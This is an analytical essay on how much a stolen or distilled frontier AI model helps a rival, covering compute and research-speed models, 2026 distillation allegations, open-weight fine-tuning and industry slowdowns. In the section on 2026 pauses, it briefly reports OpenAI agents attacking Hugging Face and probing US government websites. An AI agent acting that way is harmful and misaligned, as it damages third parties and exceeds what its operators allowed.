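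The column for twice the computing power matches the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent, and the last column uses 80,000 Hours' estimate of the American advantage over China.

Before any multiplier, with an exponent of 0.4 and a tenth of the leader's computing power, the thief completes less than five months of the leader's ordinary research in a year. If both use the same model, with a multiplier of 3, the leader completes 36 months of ordinary research in a year and the thief about 14. With its own weaker model, which has a multiplier of 1.5, the thief would have completed about seven. The theft doubles the thief's output, but the thief still falls another 22 months of research behind over the year. With an exponent of 1, the thief would complete less than four months even with the copied model.

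Nobody knows the exponent, and 0.4 is only an illustration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that attempts to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of experiment compute have been inconclusive. They suggest looking at research budgets instead, because if companies divide these sensibly, the share spent on an input should roughly show how strongly research depends on it. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. That would make the exponent for computing power no more than about two thirds, if doubling research effort doubles the speed of research.

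In AI 2027, DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace with half its computing power, which would fit progress proportional to computing power (an exponent of 1). But OpenBrain also has a better model by then, so AI 2027 probably assumes a lower exponent. OpenBrain later runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because the copies cannot all run their experiments at once.

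The exponent probably rises as models take over more of the research. While people do most of it, a country with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by hiring good researchers. Once copies of a model do the research, the number of researchers depends on chips too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* outlines one future from an Anthropic paper, in which AI automates much of AI development under human direction and 100 people do the work of 100,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a further one, in which models improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. In that future, a thief who stole the weights could run as many researchers as its chips allowed.

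A thief would catch up with the leader on the day it got the stolen model running, but would then fall behind again unless it had as much computing power as the leader. This weakens Aschenbrenner's conclusion that any American lead would vanish.

A thief with fewer chips may also gain less from each discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pre-training algorithms improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. One possible reason is that many techniques help only in very large training runs. Another is that developers have looked mainly for techniques that suit the large runs they were planning, in which case a thief could set its automated researchers to look for techniques that suit small ones.

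The thief would benefit if good ideas began to run out. *AI 2027* estimates that a multiplier of 100 would compress five to ten years of ordinary research into 18 to 37 days, after which improvements would become very hard to find. A thief with a multiplier of 10 would reach the same point in six months to a year. The leader could do a lot with a head start of several months, but the thief would end up with nearly the same algorithms.

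### What companies reported in 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the best evidence of real companies' progress. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The table also includes results from Anthropic and from two surveys that Cunningham and colleagues describe. All of these figures are self-reported.

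| Evidence (2026) | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Anthropic's engineers, April | Claude makes them about 4 times as productive | The engineers |
| METR's survey of technical workers, May | AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive | The workers |
| Choices between research options, April | Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models of 2025 | Anthropic |
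| Anthropic's index of research automation, August | Claude led 26% of the company's AI research, under human supervision, against less than 1% in February | Anthropic, which had its own models do the rating |
| Use of agents in OpenAI's research organisation, August | 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work | OpenAI |
| Tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI, most of 2026 | A person intervened in over half of the successful ones | OpenAI, using an AI system to classify the tasks |
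| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | No sustained twofold acceleration of research | Anthropic |

The last result is consistent with the others, although it looks surprising beside them. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude presumably also helps with the work that people lead, so the real gain may be larger. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit progress.

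eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-days measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent may spend a day on something that turns out to be useless. OpenAI says that high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents produce, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.

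Anthropic was similarly cautious in July, when it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Investors like to hear about fast progress, but a company that reports dramatic acceleration may have to follow stricter safety rules or face demands to slow down. Anthropic's own rules set a threshold for automated AI research, and the company judged that Opus 5 had not crossed it. Conflicting figures from one company, such as the engineers' fourfold estimate and the lack of a sustained twofold acceleration, suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or that faster coding doesn't make the rest of research much faster.

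A thief who copied one of these models would therefore still need researchers to choose the projects and correct the agents. A country with no AI industry would lack those researchers, whereas in Aschenbrenner's scenario it could rely on the model alone. Among those with researchers, the largest gains would go to a Chinese developer, which can use American models only in limited or disguised ways, and to anyone who copied a model before its release.

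Running agents would take chips as well. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. At the median rate, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use about $150 million worth of agents. A leading developer could afford that, but it is more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in the year before its stock market listing. A thief would not, however, pay the developer's profit margin, which is included in these prices.

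### Whether faster research would feed on itself

A better model speeds up research, which leads to an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this effect would have to be for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power.

One analysis measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In past data, a model scores one point higher for roughly every 15% increase in computing power or in the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year while research inputs have grown about threefold, so the analysis assumes that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, each point brings the next one, and progress speeds up. If it adds less than 15%, the effect gets weaker with each round.

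Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, AI brought little or no measurable gain in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean about 4% a point. But they also think the effect is getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

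The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much a copied model would speed up a thief's research today. A Chinese developer seven months behind the best American model trails it by about eight points. If each point speeds up research by 9%, copying that model would about double the developer's research speed at first. Over the seven months before its own models caught up with the copy, the developer would do about three extra months' worth of research, or about six extra weeks' worth if each point adds 4%.

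If algorithms account for half of progress, three extra months of research would cut the thief's lag by about a month and a half. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the thief has enough chips to run the copy as widely as Anthropic runs Claude and to test the resulting ideas. With 2026 models, then, a copy would be useful for research but would not let anyone catch up.

A return above 15% would change this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the change with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. The number depends on how strongly AI contributes to research, how well improvements carry over to the next model, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress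 gets harder. A developer could pass 1 before anyone noticed faster progress, and could also make fast progress without passing 1.

How long a development cycle takes and how well improvements carry over depend on the developer's chips, data and training systems as well as on the model. The same weights could therefore set off self-sustaining progress at the company that trained them but fail to do so for a thief, whose development cycles would be slower.

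## Copying each generation in turn

A copied model is soon outdated, but a follower could copy each new one. One who managed this every time would stay near the frontier without building full training capacity. Stealing weights repeatedly would be hard, because each theft gives the developer a reason to tighten its security. Distillation is much easier to repeat, because the follower only has to use the leader's model and collect its answers. American companies and government agencies say that Chinese developers have been doing this since at least late 2024.

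### What a customer can learn from a model's answers

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. If a language model gives one word a 60% chance of coming next and another a 25% chance, the student learns to give them the same chances. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the words the model picked, so they have to use its finished answers as training text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, prefers to call this synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

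Anyone who holds a model's weights can read every probability it assigns, so a stolen model makes a better teacher than a rented one. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each step. With an ordinary teacher, a small student model rose from 18.9% accuracy to 33.6%. With a teacher first improved through reinforcement learning, the same student reached between 38.5% and 43.7%. The student's gain was a steady fraction of the teacher's and levelled off when the teacher stopped improving.

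A rented model can write, filter and grade training data just as a copied one can. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), followers also get the teacher model to set out its reasoning step by step, then train the student model on that reasoning.

A follower cannot copy the reinforcement learning itself, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert notes that producing these attempts takes most of the computing power. Distilled answers mainly help at the start, by getting the student to its first successes. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra points out that a developer can manage without even this help. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no starting examples, although the process was less efficient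 and the result slightly odd.

Distillation also transfers some abilities better than others. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that it helped reasoning more than factual recall in tests on a model with about a billion weights. The size of the student model matters too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that learned from it, using mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

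| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model a fifth the size of its teacher does nearly as well on the easier problems in MATH but falls far behind on AIME and GPQA. A follower with few chips therefore cannot distill all of a frontier model's abilities into a model small enough to train and run cheaply.

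None of the students beat the teacher. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) describes its synthetic data as limited by what the teacher can do. Lambert thinks the limit is less strict in practice. He recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to good internal distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could use unreleased versions of Opus and its own training systems, and a follower who buys answers has neither.

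### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) details the company's February accusation that three Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the exchanges focused on Claude's strengths, which were programming, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Freifeld's Reuters story *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Anthropic also said in the letter that distillation was helping China to reach the abilities of its Mythos Preview model.

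In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Lambert guessed that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column of the table applies his guess to each of Anthropic's figures.

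| Accuser and date (2026) | Accused | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
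| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | All four, StepFun and Z.AI | Millions | "Billions" (the agencies' figure) |

Tom's Hardware reported that several of the Chinese companies deny extracting American models' abilities. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check those records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies and supports tighter chip export controls.

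Lambert accepts that the campaigns happened but thinks their importance varies. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges a small experiment with a negligible effect on its models. The totals for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the Allen Institute's open model, Olmo 3, learned from about 20 billion tokens of example answers.

The agencies go much further, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it took.

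Some details in their advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant newer versions, but GPT-5 also came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

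The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because there was too little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out in July, which left only a few weeks to collect answers, filter them, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could still have added some data late in post-training, and the agencies may have evidence they have not published.

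### How much distillation adds

Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. CNAS explains that measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier. Outsiders have neither the original models nor the data. Chinese models' abilities do not settle the question either. They come closer to American models in science and programming than in abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This may be because science and programming are easier to distil, or just as easily because Chinese developers put their limited resources into skills that earn money.

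Epoch AI offers the nearest thing to an estimate. It asks whether a developer can make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute, which is generous to some Chinese companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) together. Epoch looks at how much compute distillation has saved in other cases:

- Learning from R1 improved smaller models' scores as much as several times more pre-training compute would have on GPQA, and hundreds of times more or better on MATH.
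- Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation alone saved less.
- OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are probably distilled from models several times their size, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin because the three cases measure different things and distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

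A saving of that size could explain the entire fourfold efficiency advantage that Chinese developers would need if the United States had 16 times their computing power. If the American lead in chips is closer to 4.5 times, almost nothing is left for distillation to explain.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that several other factors were at least as important. She said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that there is strong evidence of distillation, but that a follower can't use it to steal a whole model. Distillation lets developers speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying data. She warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely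 innovative". She also listed other ways to obtain know-how, such as hacking, insiders and researchers changing jobs.

Toner was judging from public information five months before the agencies published their advisory. Even so, the evidence the agencies made public is mostly about how much the companies took, with little about how much their models improved.

CNAS argues that distillation is important because the accused companies, which are skilled and face fierce competition, would hardly run such large campaigns if the results were poor. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". It also says China's industry for expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped, perhaps because Chinese AI developers get their data from American models.

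The argument from effort is weaker than it looks because distillation is cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize assumed for reinforcement learning, MiniMax's alleged 130 to 325 billion tokens would cost about $2 million to $5 million. That is at most a few percent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year, and the company might well pay that much for something only moderately useful.

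The Zyphra researcher's explanation fits these prices. Leading Western developers pay specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers, and Zyphra itself, prefer to get similar material from a model because it is much cheaper. On this view, losing access to American models would make data more expensive, but Chinese developers could replace what they lost because China has plenty of specialists who could do the work.

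Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Adding another model's answers to the training data is a difficult research problem. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and answers from the wrong teacher can make a student worse. He still expects distillation to help when a developer enters a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

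### What others have built on open weights

Open-weight models are a useful test of how much a follower can gain by copying, because anyone can download the same weights. If weights were enough, many companies should by now have built a frontier model from a downloaded one.

The best-documented attempt is by Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of no more than three dozen engineers and scientists improved Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time. The team continued the model's pre-training on carefully selected text, trained it to prefer better answers, then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing long research reports with citations. At each stage, they checked that the model had not lost older skills. They avoided large-scale distillation,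 which needs a stronger teacher model and seldom produces a student that surpasses the teacher.

The work took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5. The final training run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, specialists, outside suppliers and earlier research. The final run was about 1% of that total, which excludes the pre-training Alibaba had already paid for. Starting from Alibaba's weights spared Thomson Reuters the most expensive single run, but the company still had to pay to learn how to train a model well.

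| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (the starting model) | Thomson 1.0 Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Reading long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Programming | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |

Chen and colleagues regard the starting model as broadly equal to the frontier of November 2025, and say their training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading companies. The results are impressive for the money, but the average makes them look better than they are. About a third of the gain comes from one test of political neutrality, and ten of the 24 tests are about law, the company's speciality. The model got worse at programming, the skill that has earned Anthropic so much. The main comparison also leaves out Claude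 Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Thomson came close to a strong closed model but did not reach the frontier.

In a separate blind comparison, experts preferred Thomson's answers to those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Thomson had access to licensed legal and news databases, while the others searched the open web. The results clearly favored Thomson on legal questions and were mixed on general ones. This may be enough for Thomson Reuters, which now has a model that it can run at cost, that works well with data its competitors lack, and that no supplier can withdraw.

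Other companies train their models on the outputs of open ones. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up that pre-trained its model Inkling itself but began post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American developers forbid competitors to train on the outputs of their closed models, so Sequoia argues that a Western company may find it easier to learn from a Chinese model than from an American one. If the allegations against Moonshot are true, some of what Inkling learned may have come originally from Claude.

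The gap between open and closed models may be narrowing. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have matched the first closed model of each generation in half the time it took in the previous one. This measures how quickly the best open developers catch up, and most of them pre-train their own models. There is no public sign that anyone has taken the lead by improving another company's open weights. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, where the leading companies train their own models from scratch.

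A thief would start from a newer model than Thomson Reuters did, but the company's uneven results suggest that further training would still improve the stolen model mainly in the fields the thief chose.

### What a repeat copier depends on

A follower that relies on copying cannot start until the leader releases something. Its delay behind the leader's best model has three parts:

lag = time the leader keeps the model private + time to collect answers + time to train on them

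Anthropic says Alibaba collected answers for 45 days, and Thomson's final training run took three weeks. Even if a follower needed no time for testing or failed experiments, it would finish about nine weeks after the leader's release. A new model has typically taken the top score on Epoch AI's index after about seven weeks, so another model would usually have passed the one the follower copied. MiniMax seems to have felt this pressure. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

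The leader controls how long a model stays private. Epoch AI thinks leaders will increasingly gain from using their best models for their own research. A follower that buys a model's answers gets nothing from one its developer uses only in-house.

Withholding models, however, would deprive leading developers of the revenue they need to pay for the next one, and customers want to build the best model into their own software. Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling this kind of access, though some may keep their best models inside their own products. While a model is on sale, somebody can collect its answers. Blocking one company may not be enough because, as CNAS points out, once a Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can learn from the Chinese model instead.

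A follower that lost access would be left with its last copy unless it had built its own means of improving it. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* expects a temporary setback for some Chinese developers, worst for the independent ones. Large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos and the records of how people use Xiaomi's devices. Lambert adds that Chinese developers already have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, so they could keep improving their models without answers from American ones.

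## What a slowdown in AI progress does to the value of one model

The estimates of how long a copied model stays useful assumed that the frontier keeps rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If progress slowed, a copy could stay useful longer, but that depends on who slows down.

### Everyone slows down, or only the leader

Let s be the new speed of AI progress as a fraction of the old speed, so s is one half if the speed halves. Suppose a thief copies the leading model, with score F, on the day the slowdown begins. The thief's own programme is L years behind, a gap of g × L points at the old speed of g points a year.

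If everyone slows down equally, the scores t years later are:

newest model = F + s × g × t

copied model = F

thief's own best model = F − g × L + s × g × t

The thief's researchers have the same number of points to make up but gain them more slowly, so they need L ÷ s years to match the copy. At half speed, a thief who is normally four months behind gets eight months of advantage from the copy. The copy also trails the frontier by seven points after a year instead of 14.

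If only the leader slows down, the thief's programme carries on at the old speed and matches the copy after L years, exactly as before. It then keeps improving until it catches up with the leader's newest model:

time to reach the frontier = L ÷ (1 − s)

At half speed, a thief who starts four months behind also needs eight months to do that. The table uses a lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models.

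| Speed after the slowdown | Everyone slows: copy beats thief's own work for | Only the leader slows: copy beats thief's own work for | Only the leader slows: thief's own work reaches the frontier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 9 months | 7 months | 28 months |
| Half | 14 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 28 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Zero | Until progress resumes | 7 months | 7 months |

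A leader that slows down alone loses its lead even if no one steals from it. It still has its chips, data and staff, but it turns them into better models more slowly than before, so its training capacity protects the lead less.

A slowdown might also affect only the follower, for instance because of export controls. The follower would then take L ÷ s to match the copy through its own work, as in a general slowdown, but the copy would fall behind the frontier at the usual rate. Tighter chip controls therefore give a country more reason to steal weights, provided it still has enough chips to run them.

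The formulas treat the follower's speed as independent of the leader's, which is probably wrong for developers who train on American models' answers. If the leader stopped releasing better models, these developers would stop getting better answers to train on and would slow down too. A slowdown that began with the leader alone would then become more like a general one.

### What could cause a slowdown

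A worldwide shortage of chips or electricity would slow everyone. Effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year. If a shortage froze the size of training runs, effective compute would grow only through better algorithms, at about threefold a year. Epoch's index rises by about one point for each fixed percentage increase in effective compute, so progress would fall to about log 3 ÷ log 15, or 40%, of its old speed. An advantage that now lasts seven months would last about 17. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

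If a shortage were only local, for example because American data centres could not get enough power, the leader would slow down and its competitors would catch up.

A shortage of good training text, which Ord suspected in 2025, would affect the leading developer first, because it has already used the most. Followers would keep improving until they reached the same limit, and then progress would stall for everyone. A thief who copied the best model would save the months needed to reach that limit but gain no further advantage.

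Ord's scenario, in which AI improves mainly by using more computing power at inference, fits neither case neatly. The weights would hardly improve, so a stolen copy would stay current for a long time, but a thief with few chips would miss most of the gains.

Deliberate pauses resemble a general slowdown if the followers join in and a leader-only slowdown if they do not.

Diminishing returns are harder to classify because their effect depends on the cause. If researchers ran out of good ideas, everyone would slow down. If each extra dollar spent on training bought less improvement, the biggest spender would slow down the most and smaller developers would catch up.

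### How small budgets might close in on large ones

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) works out this last possibility mathematically. Its "meek" models are those trained or run on a small, fixed budget. Gundlach and Lynch also worked on the study of falling inference prices.

They measure a model by its loss, which shows how badly it predicts the next token, so a lower loss is better. They use a published formula relating loss to C, the number of calculations in training:

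loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

In this formula, the loss can never fall below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the second's about 14-fold. With these figures, the formula gives the following results.

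| Years | How many times more the large developer spends | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then closes, even though the large developer's spending has grown to hundreds of thousands of times the small one's. When Gundlach and colleagues let the growth in spending slow or stop after five years, the gap hardly changed, because by then extra money was buying so little.

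People who only want to run a model catch up even faster. The paper assumes that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so someone with a fixed budget can run a much larger model each year and eventually the best one.

If this is right, neither a model's weights nor the capacity to train the next one confers power for long. A copied frontier model would soon have little advantage over one trained cheaply, and a leader's enormous training capacity would give it a shrinking lead. But this analysis describes changes over years, while the thefts that concern governments bring benefits within months. A follower that copied the leader's model when the gap was widest would still gain a lot.

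In the paper, models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had quickly closed in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the evidence on training was inconclusive. Few developers disclose their training compute, so the researchers used the number of weights as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap was constant or growing.

Gundlach and colleagues also assume that models learn from a fixed stock of human text. They are unsure whether their results hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which account for a growing share of progress. They also note that a small difference in loss can matter a great deal in a contest, where the slightly better player keeps winning. In their calculations, the large developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

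OpenAI has since published figures that make the assumption about loss look doubtful. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) cites them from a post by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. On OpenAI's own test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at around 0.7.

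The difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.08, about as large as the gap that remains after ten years in the table. The two measures are not directly comparable, since OpenAI's text comes from its internal code. Still, that difference separated a useful chatbot from a much more capable one, so a large gap in what models can do may remain even as the gap in loss closes. Pachocki also notes that reasoning at length makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, so loss doesn't reflect some of the leaders' progress.

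### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In late September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. OpenAI was still selling a new model, GPT-6.2, by November.

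*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are worth studying, and he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He said pacing means giving developers time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, rather than halting training.

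Rival developers largely agreed with Amodei's slowdown plan, but governments did not. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump said no. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese scholars had already questioned Anthropic's motives in June, when Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed for a stock market listing days before an earlier appeal to slow down.

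At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic also took several steps alone:

- It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
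- It paused the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (making models behave as people intend) and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

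Some readers doubted that the six-week pause in pretraining would slow Anthropic. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, but another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower.

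### What a slowdown by the leaders alone would cost

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The formulas show why he cannot get his extra year or two by slowing American companies alone.

Suppose the leader is a year away from a critical level of capability at the present speed. The leader would have to work at half speed to delay reaching it by one year, and at a third of the speed to delay by two. A follower seven months behind that kept the present speed would reach the critical level after 19 months, five months before a leader at half speed and 17 months before one at a third. A follower a whole year behind would arrive at the same time as the leader at half speed.

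Leavy (2026) objects, in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, that the plan would benefit China. Alberto thinks the West could slow down without losing its lead, because China is too far behind. That could be true of a slowdown lasting a few weeks, but not of one lasting a year or more, unless Chinese developers slow down as well.

Amodei's plan includes measures to slow Chinese AI developers. He wants to keep American chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. He also supports stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. If these measures worked, both sides would slow down and the leader would keep its lead.

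But a copied model also keeps its value longest when everyone slows down. If both sides moved at half speed, a copy would give a Chinese developer 14 months of advantage instead of seven. The chip controls would make it harder to train an equal model, and the measures against distillation would remove a substitute for copying the weights. A slowdown that held everyone back would therefore leave stealing the weights as one of the few quick ways forward.

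### Whether a pause makes theft pay more

A thief who copies the best model in the world usually has the best model for about two months. If the leading developers stopped development altogether, the copy would match their best model until they resumed, and the thief would not need to steal again. A pause in releases gives outsiders another reason to steal, because they can neither rent an unreleased model nor train on its answers. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a thief who copied a model as soon as it finished training could use it for AI research before Anthropic did.

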